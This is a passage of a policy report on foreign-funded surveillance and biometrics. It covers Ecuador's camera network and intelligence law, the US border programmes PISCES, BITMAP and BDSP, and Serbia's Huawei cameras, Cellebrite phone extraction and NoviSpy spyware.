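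In June 2026 Ecuador and the United States signed the "Secure Border" project (Chanatasig Solórzano, *Ecuador y Estados Unidos firman acuerdo de seguridad fronteriza*, 2026). Police, soldiers, customs and migration officials are to share information, analyse risks and mount operations based on intelligence, starting with a pilot on the northern border. In November the governments signed two more deals, on illicit money, kidnapping and illegal gold mining, to which US Democrats objected, according to The Rio Times' *Ecuador and US Sign Deals on Crime Money* (2026).

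American personnel have also come for temporary stays, despite the constitutional ban on foreign military bases, which voters refused to lift in a November 2025 referendum. In August 2026 the interior ministry issued a procedure for the entry and registration of US military personnel, as Echeverria Vásquez (2026) reported in *Lo que cambia con el nuevo procedimiento para militares de EE. UU*.

Published accounts of these deals mention no limit on who may watch Ecuador's cameras or how long the police may keep footage. The Leahy law applies, as it does in Kenya, but it does not cover surveillance. In September 2025, the European Union also signed an agreement with Ecuador on exchanging data with Europol, the EU's police agency. EU law requires such agreements to protect the personal data that Europol sends. This condition is stronger, but it does not cover video recorded on a street in Quito.

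### The 2025 intelligence law

While these ties were growing, Noboa's government widened the powers of its own intelligence services. The Intelligence Law took effect on 11 June 2025 and joined police, prison, financial and customs intelligence in one national system. The bill's official justification, published in Expreso's *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica de Inteligencia* (2025), was that it would protect the state and people's rights against growing threats.

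Critics mainly objected that the law let the intelligence services demand information from public bodies and companies, and intercept communications, without a court order. That power could cover ECU 911's recordings, in which case the law would have legalised the kind of access that caused a scandal in 2019.

Four Ecuadorian organisations, including the human rights group INREDH, challenged the law on 18 July. On 4 August the Constitutional Court agreed to hear the case and provisionally suspended twelve of the law's articles (Corte Constitucional del Ecuador). Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights group, filed a brief assessing the law and its regulations against human rights standards.

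Ecuadorian judges ordered the suspension four days after Noem's visit, in a case that Ecuadorian groups had brought. The suspension limited surveillance more firmly than any published term of the American agreements. Noboa responded on 12 August by leading a march against the court in Quito. Because the suspension was provisional, the law's future depends on the court's final ruling.

### Control of the cameras in 2026

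American cooperation has left the rules for the cameras largely unchanged and has not fully replaced China as a partner. Chinese grants were still arriving in October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Ecuador Geopolitics Explained 2026* (2026). The American action that most clearly affected ECU 911 itself was the sanctioning of CEIEC, which made the network harder to maintain.

The National Assembly has begun work on a law to regulate video surveillance. In June 2026 ECU 911's director, Juan Carlos Paladines, asked the committee handling the bill for access to the cameras of other public institutions and private bodies, but only in specific cases and within legal limits, according to Asamblea Nacional del Ecuador's *ECU 911 plantea integrar cámaras públicas y privadas para fortalecer la seguridad*. If the bill defines those cases narrowly and requires a record of each request, it could give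 Ecuador its first proper controls on who sees the video. Otherwise, it would mainly give operators access to more cameras.

In August, before any such law was in place, the national government took control of Quito city council's cameras. Noboa said they could not serve "espionage networks" (Mantilla, *Daniel Noboa sobre las cámaras de Quito*, 2026). The mayor, Pabel Muñoz, who belongs to Correa's party, replied that nobody had misused them and that they already operated within ECU 911 (Teleamazonas, *Pabel Muñoz*, 2026). Moreno had made a similar accusation against Correa in 2019. Both presidents cited spying as a reason not to trust their rivals with the cameras, whereas a rule on access would also have bound their own officials.

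When Ecuador held elections on 29 November 2026, ECU 911 assigned 1,285 cameras exclusively to the areas around polling stations. Ecuador had so many killings that operators had good reason to watch for violence. But the cameras could also show who was organising for each party outside, and Ecuador still had no dedicated law on which agencies could receive the images.

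## United States border biometrics: PISCES and BITMAP

Ecuador's July 2025 biometric deal with Washington is part of a much older American effort to identify travellers before they reach the United States. The State Department's border-screening system for partner countries, PISCES, dates from 1997. Around 2011 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began BITMAP, which equips foreign officers to take migrants' biometrics and check them against American databases. The United States wants to search the data, so it has a stronger interest in how the recipient runs the system than a Chinese state bank that finances street cameras has, since the bank mainly wants repayment and sales for Chinese firms.

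### What PISCES does at a border post

The Personal Identification Secure Comparison and Evaluation System (PISCES) uses biometric technology largely from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor, according to Biometric Update's *Somalia's biometric border overhaul signals deeper US engagement*. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2011), an audit for the US Congress, explains that partner countries receive the software, computers, maintenance and training.

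At the border, the software compares each traveller's details with the receiving country's list of known or suspected terrorists. These lists contain names, dates of birth and passport numbers, so someone travelling on another person's passport would pass the check. The State Department therefore began adding biometrics in the 2010 fiscal year. The United States shares its own terrorist list under separate agreements. In May 2011 it had such agreements with 23 countries.

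In that fiscal year PISCES processed about 150,000 travellers a day in 17 countries. They included Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda and Zambia, which all later bought police camera networks, or borrowed to buy them, mostly from Chinese firms. By 2025 PISCES was in 23 countries.

GAO found that the US government had no overall measure of progress against terrorist travel. US embassy staff in Kenya told the auditors that people smugglers stood outside the airport and signalled through the window to corrupt officers which passengers to let past unchecked. PISCES cannot flag passengers who are not screened, and no American programme dealt directly with corruption in passport and immigration offices.

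The United States evidently did not require countries to have a privacy law before supplying PISCES. Uganda and Kenya were using the system nine years before they passed their data protection acts, and Zambia about eleven years before.

### How the UN made border biometrics a duty

In December 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2396 on foreign terrorist fighters, people who travel abroad to join groups such as Islamic State and may later return. It requires every UN member to use airline passenger data, keep watchlists of known and suspected terrorists, and collect biometrics.

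In the passage quoted in Statewatch's *PNR for all*, the UN Security Council "decides" that states "shall develop and implement systems to collect biometric data", and UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. The Council only "calls upon" other states to provide money and technical help, and "encourages" governments to share the data. A poor country must therefore have a biometric system even if no other state helps pay for it.

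At the meeting, the American delegate welcomed "new tools and new obligations" for countries around the world (UN Security Council, 2017). A US statement quoted in Identity Week's *United Nations Security Council passes biometric resolution* was more candid, saying that the United States had used these tools for years and that the international community had now embraced them.

Before 2017, a government offered PISCES was free to refuse it. Under the resolution it needs some such system to comply with a Council decision, so the donor does not have to make biometrics a condition of its aid, and ministers can cite the UN when people at home object. A government could also comply with Chinese equipment or with MIDAS, the International Organization for Migration's border system, so the resolution does not favour American suppliers.

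The Council required states to respect domestic law and international human rights law, which campaigners can cite in court. But a reference to domestic law adds little protection in a country with no data protection law, and the resolution sets no limit on how long states may keep fingerprints. Although the biometric clause is about identifying terrorists, a border system has to check ordinary travellers to find them. Security Council Report's *February 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018) notes that the Council also asked states to investigate the families accompanying suspected fighters, including children.

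Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism until 2023, criticised the Council for imposing biometric collection without binding safeguards and leaving each government to decide who counts as a terrorist. The UN Countering Terrorist Travel Programme, which gives governments software for screening airline passengers, replies that it also helps them with legislation and data protection. That help is a strong safeguard only if a country must pass the law before it gets the software. The objection about definitions is harder to answer, because Niger's military government has already used a database of terrorism suspects against allies of the president it overthrew.

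### How BITMAP works

BITMAP, the Biometric Identification Transnational Migration Alert Program, differs from PISCES in that the searches go to American databases. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Senate Report 115-419* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. ICE's investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations, gives officers in a partner country equipment and training.
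2. The officers take biometrics and personal details from foreigners whom they consider a possible threat.
3. They check these against US records, including the FBI's terrorist list and criminal fingerprints, the Defense Department's biometric files, and IDENT, the main biometric database of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).
4. The new record goes into US databases, so American officers can recognise the person if they meet later.

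In step 2, the partner's officers decide whom to enrol, and no judge reviews their choice in advance. The fingerprints then stay in American files unless somebody removes them, even if the suspicion was groundless.

More than a dozen countries were taking part in BITMAP in 2018, but ICE does not publish a full account of the programme. In 2026 it released a heavily redacted paper to justify giving Parsons, an American contractor, more work on BITMAP without competition. Biometric Update's *ICE moves to keep Parsons embedded in HSI overseas biometric alert program* found that the redactions hid the number of countries involved, the volume of records and the rules on keeping them. ICE argued that replacing Parsons' software and devices would take at least two years. Ecuador had a similar problem with CEIEC, but here the donor depends on the supplier.

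Congress came close to requiring more openness with a 2018 bill that would have written BITMAP into law and required annual reports. The Senate committee added a GAO audit every three years and a duty to delete most data on US citizens, though almost everyone enrolled is a foreigner. The House passed the bill by 272 votes to 119, but it died in the Senate, according to Biometric Update's *A push to make a DHS biometric program permanent*. BITMAP continued without those requirements.

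### Panama, Mexico and a prison in Peru

Panama installed BITMAP at Tocumen, its main international airport, in late 2011 and later extended it to other airports and land crossings, according to Identity Week's *Panama making strong progress in biometric records*. In September 2016 it began checking people against terrorism databases. US vice-president Mike Pence said on a visit in August 2017 that Panama had shared "more than the rest of the world combined". He gave no figure, but the comparison suggests that most other partners had enrolled few people by then.

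Panama mattered because migrants heading north from South America cross the Darién jungle on its border with Colombia, more than 520,000 of them in 2023. In Biometric Update's *Panama praises US contribution to biometrics program for deportation and return*, the head of Panama's migration service says that biometrics frequently identify people with criminal records in their own countries. Panama had just signed an agreement with the United States on deportations, so these checks also help to decide whom to deport.

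According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *INTERPOL Washington and Panama Enhance Border Security*, a US project surveyed one of Panama's fusion centres, where officials pool border information, and found no direct link to Interpol's databases, which caused "significant gaps and delays". The State Department then paid for the link.

A State Department program in Mexico worked much like BITMAP. The department budgeted $75 million for scanners in immigration jails and for mobile terminals, the Press Herald reported in 2018. The money came from the Merida Initiative, a $2.5 billion American security aid package. Terminals in Mexico City and in Tapachula, in the south, recorded fingerprints, irises, tattoos and scars from tens of thousands of detained migrants, mostly Central Americans, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. Homeland Security collecting migrant biometrics in Mexico*. The system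 sent the data directly to DHS, which learned whether a detainee had a criminal conviction or belonged to a category that included potential extremists.

The biometrics of a Honduran whom Mexico detained for lacking papers could therefore enter an American database without that person having approached the United States. People in detention also cannot easily refuse a scan. American officials use the same method in prisons. In January 2026 Peru checked 241 foreign inmates at Lurigancho prison in Lima with equipment from Homeland Security Investigations. Biometric Update's *US expands biometric security cooperation abroad* reports that some had criminal records in the United States or had used several identities, but gives no total.

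These examples show that the searches find people whom police would want to know about, but not how often. When the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, signed a statement of intent with Colombia in March 2025, she credited biometric cooperation with more than 1,700 deportations and 1,000 arrests, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary and Colombian Foreign Minister sign Statement of Intent* (2025). Without knowing how many people were enrolled or how many arrests were mistaken, readers can learn little from those figures about how well the system identifies suspects.

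### When DHS builds the whole system

A newer model, the Biometric Data Sharing Partnership (BDSP), goes further than BITMAP. According to its privacy assessment (DHS, 2022), DHS can use State Department aid to build a partner's border system, which then relies on IDENT to store and match its records. If the agreement permits, every set of fingerprints taken through the system enters IDENT, whether or not it matches an existing record. US officers can then search those records without asking the partner.

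DHS's reason for this arrangement is that partners typically cannot handle the volume of searches it would otherwise send them, and some cannot store enough records themselves. The arrangement also helps the partner, whose officers can see their own earlier records of a traveller. But under its rules, the United States keeps law enforcement biometrics for 75 years unless the two governments agree on a shorter period. People who have never visited the country, and never intend to, could therefore stay in its files for life. DHS says it would not use their data in its decisions until it encountered them.

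In exchange, the partner receives access to IDENT, a database that held more than 270 million identities from over 40 American agencies in 2022, according to a DHS offer to foreign governments described by Statewatch (2022). DHS has long planned to replace IDENT with a newer system, HART, but GAO's *Biometric Identity System* (2023) found significant shortcomings in the project's management and handling of privacy.

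### What the partner has to promise

According to DHS's assessment, its information-sharing agreements normally require the partner to:

- search for agreed purposes only, with a code on each request giving the reason;
- keep a log of the data it sends and receives;
- get American consent before passing on American data to anyone else;
- report privacy breaches, and correct errors promptly, preferably within 48 hours;
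- take part in regular reviews and audits.

Most of these terms protect American data from misuse by the partner. The partner's duties to the people it fingerprints are looser. DHS "encourages" partners to tell these people how their data will be shared, and seeks assurances that they can ask for corrections. Unlike the European Investment Bank in Nigeria, DHS does not require a working data protection authority.

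What DHS calls an agreement legally binds both governments to follow the privacy provisions, while what it calls an arrangement is only a political commitment to do so. In either case the main sanction is to end the cooperation, and DHS admits that this cannot undo any sharing that has already happened.

BDSP gives the donor much better end-use monitoring than a camera project does, because DHS receives every search. DHS counts searches each week by purpose code and can look into a sudden rise. A partner could still enter a false code to track an exiled journalist, but the search would leave a record in Washington. DHS acknowledges that it has "no control" over whom a partner enrols.

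The assessment lists 17 privacy risks and describes 14 as only partially mitigated, including the risk that a partner will use American data for unauthorised purposes. The department's privacy office promised to begin a compliance review within three years, which meant by November 2025.

### Who can correct a mistake

The software can match a person to someone else's record, or to the correct record when it contains a false entry, such as an officer's unfounded note that the person belongs to a gang.

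DHS reduces the first problem by searching with fingerprints instead of faces. With 270 million faces to search, the software from the London and Cardiff test would wrongly flag more than nine in ten of the people it checked, even at the stricter threshold. Fingerprints work far better for searches of this size, and trained examiners compare partial prints by eye.

Fixing the second problem depends on the victim finding out about it. US citizens and permanent residents have a legal right to ask for changes to their records. A 2015 law gives a more limited version of that right to citizens of certain other countries, mostly in the EU. A Honduran migrant has neither right. She can request her record under freedom of information law, fill in an online form for travellers who have had trouble at the border, or complain to the country that took her fingerprints, which is then supposed to inform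 DHS. But she may not know that DHS has a record of her. DHS also concedes it cannot guarantee that a foreign government will correct an error.

### Agreements since the 2025 aid freeze

In January 2025 President Donald Trump froze most American foreign aid for a review. The freeze threatened PISCES, because the State Department pays for it, and also threatened equipment for BDSP. BITMAP probably faced less disruption, since ICE pays its contractor directly. How much work stopped, and for how long, is unclear, but the programmes survived. By July 2025 Somalia had launched PISCES at key border posts with American backing, and DHS was signing new agreements in Latin America.

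| Date | Partner | Document | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Colombia | Statement of intent | American help with biometrics for tracking migration |
| July 2025 | Chile | Letter of intent | Continued sharing through BITMAP |
| July 2025 | Belize | Memorandum of cooperation | A BDSP, with about $250,000 in equipment and training |
| July 2026 | Caribbean Community's security agency | Memorandum of cooperation | DHS's first BDSP with a regional body |

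Statements and letters of intent are not normally binding, and a memorandum may or may not be. It is therefore unclear from the published announcements whether the privacy terms DHS described in 2022 are enforceable in these countries.

The continuity with older aid is clearest in Belize. *Belize and United States of America Sign MOC* (2025), from the Government of Belize Press Office, traces the partnership to an agreement under the Merida Initiative. The DHS press release on Chile said the two countries would "continue" BITMAP, but in the same release Noem spoke of having kick-started it. According to Biometric Update, Ecuador's agreement covers irregular migrants as well as suspected criminals, and its records also go to IDENT.

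The Caribbean memorandum mainly concerns countries that sell citizenship to investors, because American officials worry that buyers can use a new passport to hide their past. Checking for this is reasonable, but Biometric Update's *US, CARICOM establish regional biometric data-sharing partnership* found that the announcements did not specify which biometrics the parties would exchange, how long anyone would keep them, or how a person could challenge a wrong match. The parties aim to start before the end of 2026.

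The largest project is in Guatemala. In June 2026 the State Department invited bids to build a national biometric system for the country's migration agency, according to Biometric Update's *Washington's biometric border moves south*. The system must be able to hold 160 million fingerprints, 16 million faces and 32 million irises, enough for all ten fingers, the face and both eyes of 16 million people. That is close to Guatemala's whole population. These figures are capacity requirements, not enrolment targets, and a border agency also records many foreigners, but a system of that size could be used for far more than airport checks. Guatemala's existing migration platform, which American aid also supported, already connects directly to IDENT.

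Some of the new help also goes to police work away from the border. The State Department wants to modernise a Honduran police fingerprint system that shares criminal records with El Salvador and Guatemala. It has also sought licences for Colombian police to use Clearview AI, a face search tool built on photographs taken from the internet. No public evidence connects Clearview to the border agreement with Colombia. *Colombia Immigration Security Gets US Biometric Data Deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that a joint task force with the FBI began work in Medellín in July 2026, exchanging fingerprint and face data in real time.

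Each government keeps its own powers, most keep their own systems, and they share data under separate agreements, not through a single American database of everyone in the region. Parliaments and courts find this network harder to examine because each agreement looks modest on its own. Belize's equipment, for example, cost less than a single police command centre, but it connects the country to IDENT.

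Wealthier partners can get clearer terms. In September 2026 a framework between the United States and the EU went to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. It would set common rules for how American authorities and participating EU countries may search each other's national systems, according to *EU sends US biometric border-sharing deal to Council as deadline looms* (Kimery, 2026). The EU was also negotiating against an American deadline. But its members already have their own databases, data protection authorities and courts, so they can offer to answer searches without handing over a copy of every record. A country has much less room to bargain if DHS built its border system and stores the records in DHS's own database.

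## Serbia: Huawei cameras, a Norwegian donation and EU accession

Serbia became a candidate for EU membership in 2012 and opened negotiations in 2014. It must bring its laws into line with the EU's before it can join, and membership is a much larger reward than the World Bank had to offer Nigeria. Over the same years, Serbian police got cameras from Huawei and phone extraction tools from Norway, and used EU money to upgrade a Russian fingerprint system.

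### The Belgrade cameras

Huawei traced the project to a fatal hit-and-run in Belgrade in 2014, in a case study it later removed from its website. The driver fled to China, and Chinese police found him within days of receiving his photograph. In 2017 Serbia's interior ministry signed an agreement with Huawei. The ministry has kept the contract secret, so the public does not know the price or whether Huawei asked the police for anything besides payment.

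In early 2019 the interior minister and the police director announced 1,000 cameras at 800 places in Belgrade, according to the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy (2020), a Serbian research group. The total has grown since, though nobody outside the ministry can check it. *SERBIA* (2023), an article published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports that thousands of Huawei cameras are already in place. A later report by BIRN, a network of investigative journalists in the Balkans, puts the number at 8,000, according to Biometric Update. Some counts include body cameras and cameras in police cars, which explains part of the difference.

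According to the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy (2023), the Huawei software has separate components. One shows the cameras' output live in the command centre and plays back recordings, and a storage system keeps the results. Another, the VCM5020, recognises faces and analyses people's behaviour, and operators use it to identify someone in a recording. Police can therefore run the cameras with face recognition switched off, and the legal argument in Serbia has depended on whether they do.

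### An impact assessment after the purchase

Serbia passed a new data protection law in 2018 and modelled it on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as a candidate country is expected to do. The law requires an impact assessment before anyone starts high-risk processing of personal data. The ministry wrote one for the cameras, but only after it had chosen the supplier and announced the number of cameras. Uganda and Kenya did not write one for theirs.

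Three Serbian groups, the SHARE Foundation, Partners Serbia and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, reviewed the document and concluded that it met neither the formal nor the material conditions in the law, according to Statewatch's *Serbia*. In their view, the ministry had not shown that face recognition was necessary for public safety or that its benefit was proportionate to the risk. The ministry cited countries that rely heavily on cameras but left out places that were banning or restricting them, and it contradicted its own officials' statements to the press about how the system would work.

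These faults are serious because the assessment is where the police have to explain why a cheaper or less intrusive method would not do. Andrej Petrovski of the SHARE Foundation told RFE/RL, a US government-funded broadcaster, "They first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it."

The data protection commissioner, Milan Marinović, took a narrower position than the campaigners. After inspecting the Belgrade police, he found that they were using the existing video system lawfully, Identity Week reported. But he said that Serbia needed a legal framework before police could process biometric data, so they could film the street but not use software to identify people. When the ministry later showed interest in Griffeye, a Swedish program that can search seized pictures for a face, he told BIRN that Serbian law did not allow such sophisticated processing either. He expected the ministry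 to keep trying, according to Biometric Update, because such tools suit the police and no force would willingly give them up.

Marinović also inspected the ministry after protesters suspected that the cameras had identified them, and found that police had not used face recognition. A 2022 RFE/RL investigation found no case of it either. Its reporters established from court papers, police testimony and protesters' misdemeanour warrants that plainclothes officers had filmed demonstrators on a large scale, on doubtful legal grounds. The missing law may therefore have kept police from using face recognition, but they still watched protesters.

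### Two bills, both withdrawn

The government tried twice to introduce the missing law. A 2021 draft Law on Internal Affairs would have let police capture and process faces in public places in real time. SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* warned that Serbia would become the first European country to keep its citizens under permanent, indiscriminate biometric surveillance. Campaigners in Serbia and elsewhere in Europe took up the warning, and on 23 September 2021 the interior minister, Aleksandar Vulin, withdrew the bill at the request of President Aleksandar Vučić.

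Civic Space Watch's *SERBIA* (2021) quotes Vulin's complaint that "the cameras that made London safe were attacked in Belgrade". The comparison makes the bill look better than it was, because London's police use face recognition for a few hours at a time and publish a log of each deployment, whereas the Serbian bill provided for a permanent system.

Before its next attempt, the ministry met experts, academics and campaigners. The drafts of December 2022 allowed officers to run the identification software to find either the perpetrator or a missing victim of an offence that the state prosecutes on its own initiative, a category that includes most crimes. The police would keep pictures with biometric features for 72 hours. SHARE Foundation objected that the collection would still cover everyone who walked past, and that it would need no court order because the drafts treated it as ordinary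 police work rather than secret surveillance.

This objection applies however well the software performs. To find one suspect in a crowd, the software has to compute a template for every face, so it intrudes on everyone else whether or not it finds the suspect. A 72-hour limit shortens that intrusion but doesn't reduce the number of people affected. Supporters of the bill could fairly answer that three days is short by the standards of police records, and that a defined list of purposes was better than the existing law, which had none. The government held two public hearings, extended the consultation, and withdrew the drafts at the end of December 2022, promising wider talks.

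Serbian public bodies continued to buy facial recognition systems. NUNS's *BIRN*, a summary by a Serbian journalists' association, describes 200 city buses in Novi Sad whose cameras feed software that recognises faces and can store up to a million profiles. Privacy International's *Serbia's Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* reports that a further BIRN investigation in March 2026 found such systems in schools and hospitals, some of them able to record sound or track vehicles. The campaigners had been arguing with the interior ministry about a police law. A bus company does not need such a law to buy these systems, but it must comply with the data protection act.

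### Norway's phone extraction tools

While the camera dispute was beginning, Norway was paying for much more intrusive equipment. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reconstructed the project from records its researchers obtained under freedom of information law. The project was worth at least $678,688 and ran from 2017 to 2021. It supplied the interior ministry with the full range of Cellebrite's UFED tools and a system for analysing phones and computers. UNOPS, the UN agency that buys goods and manages projects for governments, drew up the specifications, ran the tender and delivered the equipment.

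Norway is not in the EU, but it justified the project by Serbia's wish to join. The embassy's records link the project to Chapter 24 of the accession talks, which covers justice, freedom and security. In a 2019 memorandum, the embassy, the ministry and UNOPS said the project would bring Serbia closer to EU rules on drugs, terrorism and cybercrime, which concern what the police should be able to do. The talks also include Chapter 23, on courts and fundamental rights, but the project records that Amnesty describes contain no call for Serbia to change its law on searching phones.

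Norway suspended delivery once, on 21 August 2018, when the deputy head of its Belgrade embassy wrote to UNOPS that Norway could not support anything that raised the risk of "sensitive data failing [sic] in the wrong hands". The letters contain no details of the danger, but UNOPS later explained that the embassy was worried about information security and cyber security at the ministry and the agencies under it. The embassy cleared the delivery in April 2019 because the ministry had agreed to cooperate on information security, and UNOPS handed over the equipment on 21 June 2019.

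The pause worked as a condition. Norway withheld the equipment, and within eight months the ministry promised to guard the data against outsiders, as Norway had asked. But the promise did not address the likelier danger, which was that the ministry's own officers or the intelligence service would use the tools against people who had committed no crime.

The project was also meant to train and license 30 staff of the national forensic centre in basic and advanced digital forensics. The ministry asked to cancel the training, and UNOPS recorded the cancellation in its final report. It is unclear whether the officers who used the tools had been trained to use them lawfully. A course would hardly have stopped an officer who meant to break the law, but the cancellation should have prompted questions, because the police wanted the equipment without the training, and the donor could no longer influence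 how the equipment was used once it was handed over.

Amnesty says in its summary that Norway and UNOPS failed to carry out adequate checks on human rights risks. It is more careful in its detailed account, where it says it is not clear whether either did any checks. Norway's record makes the summary's claim plausible. A 2024 evaluation for Norad, the Norwegian aid agency, found that many projects from 2018 to 2022 had weak human rights risk assessments or none. The European Ombudsman had found similar problems in the EU's trust fund projects for Africa.

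### How police opened the phones

In February 2024 police stopped Slaviša Milanov, a journalist in Dimitrovgrad, at the roadside and took him to a station, where officers asked him to leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, its mobile data and wi-fi were turned off. He sent it to Amnesty's Security Lab, which found traces of UFED and previously unknown spyware that the lab named NoviSpy. The spyware copies personal data from a phone and can turn on its microphone and camera remotely.

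The clearest sequence of events involves the phone of Nikola Ristić, a youth activist. Officers of the Security Information Agency (BIA) took him to a police station on 3 November 2024.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 10:00 | Officers bring Ristić to the station |
| 10:48 | The phone logs a crash of a kind that Amnesty associates with UFED's unlocking method |
| 11:40 | Someone installs the first NoviSpy app |
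| 11:42 | Someone installs a companion app |
| About 13:30 | BIA releases Ristić |

Neither man had given anyone his passcode, so Amnesty reasons that whoever installed the spyware must have used a tool that could get past the lock. The crash records indicate that this tool was UFED. UFED unlocked the phone, and an operator could then install an app by hand, as the owner might. UFED did not install the spyware itself, and Amnesty found no public sign that it can.

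A Human Rights Watch specialist reviewed a draft of Amnesty's report and judged the method sound, but he did not examine the phones. One NoviSpy sample connected to a block of internet addresses that belongs to BIA, and settings inside the software led to a BIA employee whom earlier leaks had tied to the purchase of Android spyware. The evidence linking UFED to the infections comes from two phones, and Ristić's had received no security updates since August 2020, so other tools could also have broken into it. The evidence for NoviSpy itself is broader, since Amnesty documented its use against three activists besides Milanov and thinks the agency targeted dozens of devices, possibly hundreds.

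The phones also do not show which licence was used to open them. Norway paid for equipment that arrived in 2019, and by 2022 the ministry was buying Cellebrite licences with its own money. Norway is therefore responsible less for those particular break-ins than for setting up the ministry's forensic system, for which its own records describe the donation as essential.

Another case in the report suggests that requiring a warrant may not be enough. In December 2023 police took Ivan Bjelić, an environmental activist, off a bus to Belgrade and showed him a written order to unlock his phone. They used UFED to gain full access to it, told him they had found nothing incriminating and let him go. Amnesty accepts that this could count as lawful in Serbia. Secret interception there requires a court order, suspicion of a serious crime on a statutory list and a time limit. Serbian courts have held that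 searching a seized phone is not secret surveillance, so these rules do not apply, even though a phone may hold years of messages and a wiretap captures only the calls made while it is in place. A donor that wanted one legal change in return for UFED could have asked Serbia to close this gap.

### The replies

Norway's foreign ministry told Amnesty that, if the reports were correct, the misuse would clearly violate the principles of Norwegian development aid and the purpose agreed with Serbia. The deputy foreign minister called the claims "alarming and, if correct, unacceptable", CTech reported, citing Reuters. The ministry said that UNOPS had been responsible for all project activities and that it expected the agency to investigate thoroughly.

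UNOPS replied that it had bought the equipment through open international competition and had monitored the project's effects "to the extent feasible" while the project was running. It pointed out that the equipment had helped Serbia's forensic laboratories renew their accreditation, which it counted as a human rights benefit. That argument has some merit, since errors by a poorly run laboratory can send innocent people to prison. But UNOPS did not answer Amnesty's question about whether anyone had assessed the risk to rights beforehand.

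The Serbian government did not comment before publication. Afterwards, BIA said it worked strictly within Serbian law and called Amnesty's allegations nonsense. The police also rejected them.

Neither UNOPS nor Norway appears to have published a result of the inquiry. Norway looked for answers to UNOPS's investigators, who deal with allegations of misconduct. UNOPS tells complainants how a case ended, but not what disciplinary measure followed. That procedure suits a case of bribery in a tender. But if UNOPS staff bought the right equipment at a fair price, the investigators could close the case without examining what Serbian officers did with it.

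### Cellebrite stops, and the ministry buys again

Cellebrite responded faster than the donor. It had told Amnesty that it licensed its products strictly for lawful use, with a warrant or consent, and that it would consider ending its relationship with any agency that broke the terms. On 25 February 2025, about ten weeks after the report, the company said it had found it appropriate to stop "the relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products "at this time". *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025), by the Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation, a Serbian press freedom group, treats this as confirmation of the abuse. Cellebrite's own wording was more guarded and did not name the customers, though suspending them would have been an odd step if its investigation had cleared them.

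Three days later Amnesty published another case. Police had held a student activist on 25 December 2024 when he tried to attend a ruling-party rally, and someone had used a Cellebrite exploit on his phone. This happened after the Amnesty report came out, so public exposure alone had evidently not stopped the practice.

The suspension did not keep the tools out of the ministry for long. In April 2025 the ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences, valid until mid-2026. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia* reports that RFE/RL journalists found the purchase on the public procurement website. The police now held 15 licences for the tablet version of UFED. The seller was MRG Import-Export, a Belgrade company, and the purchase was the fourth under a four-year framework contract it had won in 2022.

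The two facts have several possible explanations. Cellebrite may have suspended only certain units, such as those Amnesty had named, and kept the forensic laboratory as a customer. It may have lifted the suspension quietly. The reseller may also have sold licences without Cellebrite's approval, but this is less likely because Cellebrite can see who activates its software. The company has not explained, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was a sanction or only a temporary pause.

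MRG also supplies Cellebrite tools to police in Bosnia and Herzegovina and in Montenegro. Montenegro's police first got theirs with help from the local mission of the OSCE, the European security organisation, so Norway was not the only donor to help police in the region get these tools.

### EU money for a Russian fingerprint system

The EU itself paid for biometrics in Serbia. *Serbian police used EU funds to buy technology* (2026), an RFE/RL investigation translated by the Kosovo website The Geopost, reports that Serbia's forensic centre moved to a new version of a biometric system in October 2023 with €1 million from the EU's pre-accession fund, which prepares candidates for membership. The system stores and searches fingerprints, palm prints, faces and irises. Its maker, Papilon, is a Russian company that works closely with Russia's interior ministry.

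The United States had put Papilon on a trade blacklist eight months earlier, accusing it of helping Russia control the population of occupied Ukraine. The EU imposed its own sanctions on 18 December 2023, two months after the upgrade. A Commission spokesman, Guillaume Mercier, said EU support for the software dated from 2011, long before any sanctions, and the products met the standards of the time. He added that the EU could ask for its money back if the spending had broken the rules.

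The Commission wanted to make Serbian police compatible with the Prüm system, through which EU countries search one another's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records. Compatibility is a condition of membership, and it requires Serbia to collect more biometric data and make it easier to search. The EU also requires data protection laws, but the only penalty it has mentioned over this equipment is a possible refund related to sanctions. That penalty concerns the supplier's nationality, much as American pressure on Ecuador concerned Huawei.

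The upgrade is also relevant to the cameras. A December 2022 contract, again with MRG, converted the front and profile photographs of everyone registered in the Papilon databases into a format that other software could use. Filip Milošević of the SHARE Foundation thinks the ministry probably wants to connect the photographs to its video systems, which would let police identify people in footage of a protest. He is guessing at the motive, but the contract did make a large number of photographs available for use in a watchlist.

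### Face recognition without a law

By 2026 the ministry had given up trying to legalise face recognition in its police law, and a new draft contained no biometric clauses. The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026), a machine translation of BIRN's reporting, reports that the ministry had meanwhile bought and installed two face recognition programs, NeoFace Watch from the Japanese firm NEC and FindFace from the Russian firm NtechLab. According to the US Treasury, Russian authorities have used FindFace to monitor journalists, political activists and men avoiding the draft.

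The claim that both programs are running depends on one anonymous source in the ministry, and the ministry did not answer BIRN's questions. Other evidence makes the purchases plausible. The ministry's 2019 procurement plan listed an NEC face recognition system, though no tender appeared. That year Qurium, a non-profit that investigates digital attacks, found a FindFace server in Serbia, hosted by the same company that later hosted NoviSpy. In 2020 a founder of NtechLab named Serbia among its customers. This evidence does not show how often police use the software, or on whom.

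If the source is right, dropping the clauses was not a concession. Opponents could have tried to amend a bad face recognition bill in parliament or challenged it in the Constitutional Court, but when the law does not mention the software, they have nothing to amend and can bring a case only once someone finds out that the police have used it on them. However, the software remains unlawful on the commissioner's reading, so prosecutors would find it hard to rely on a match in court, and the ministry has good reason to keep its use limited and quiet.

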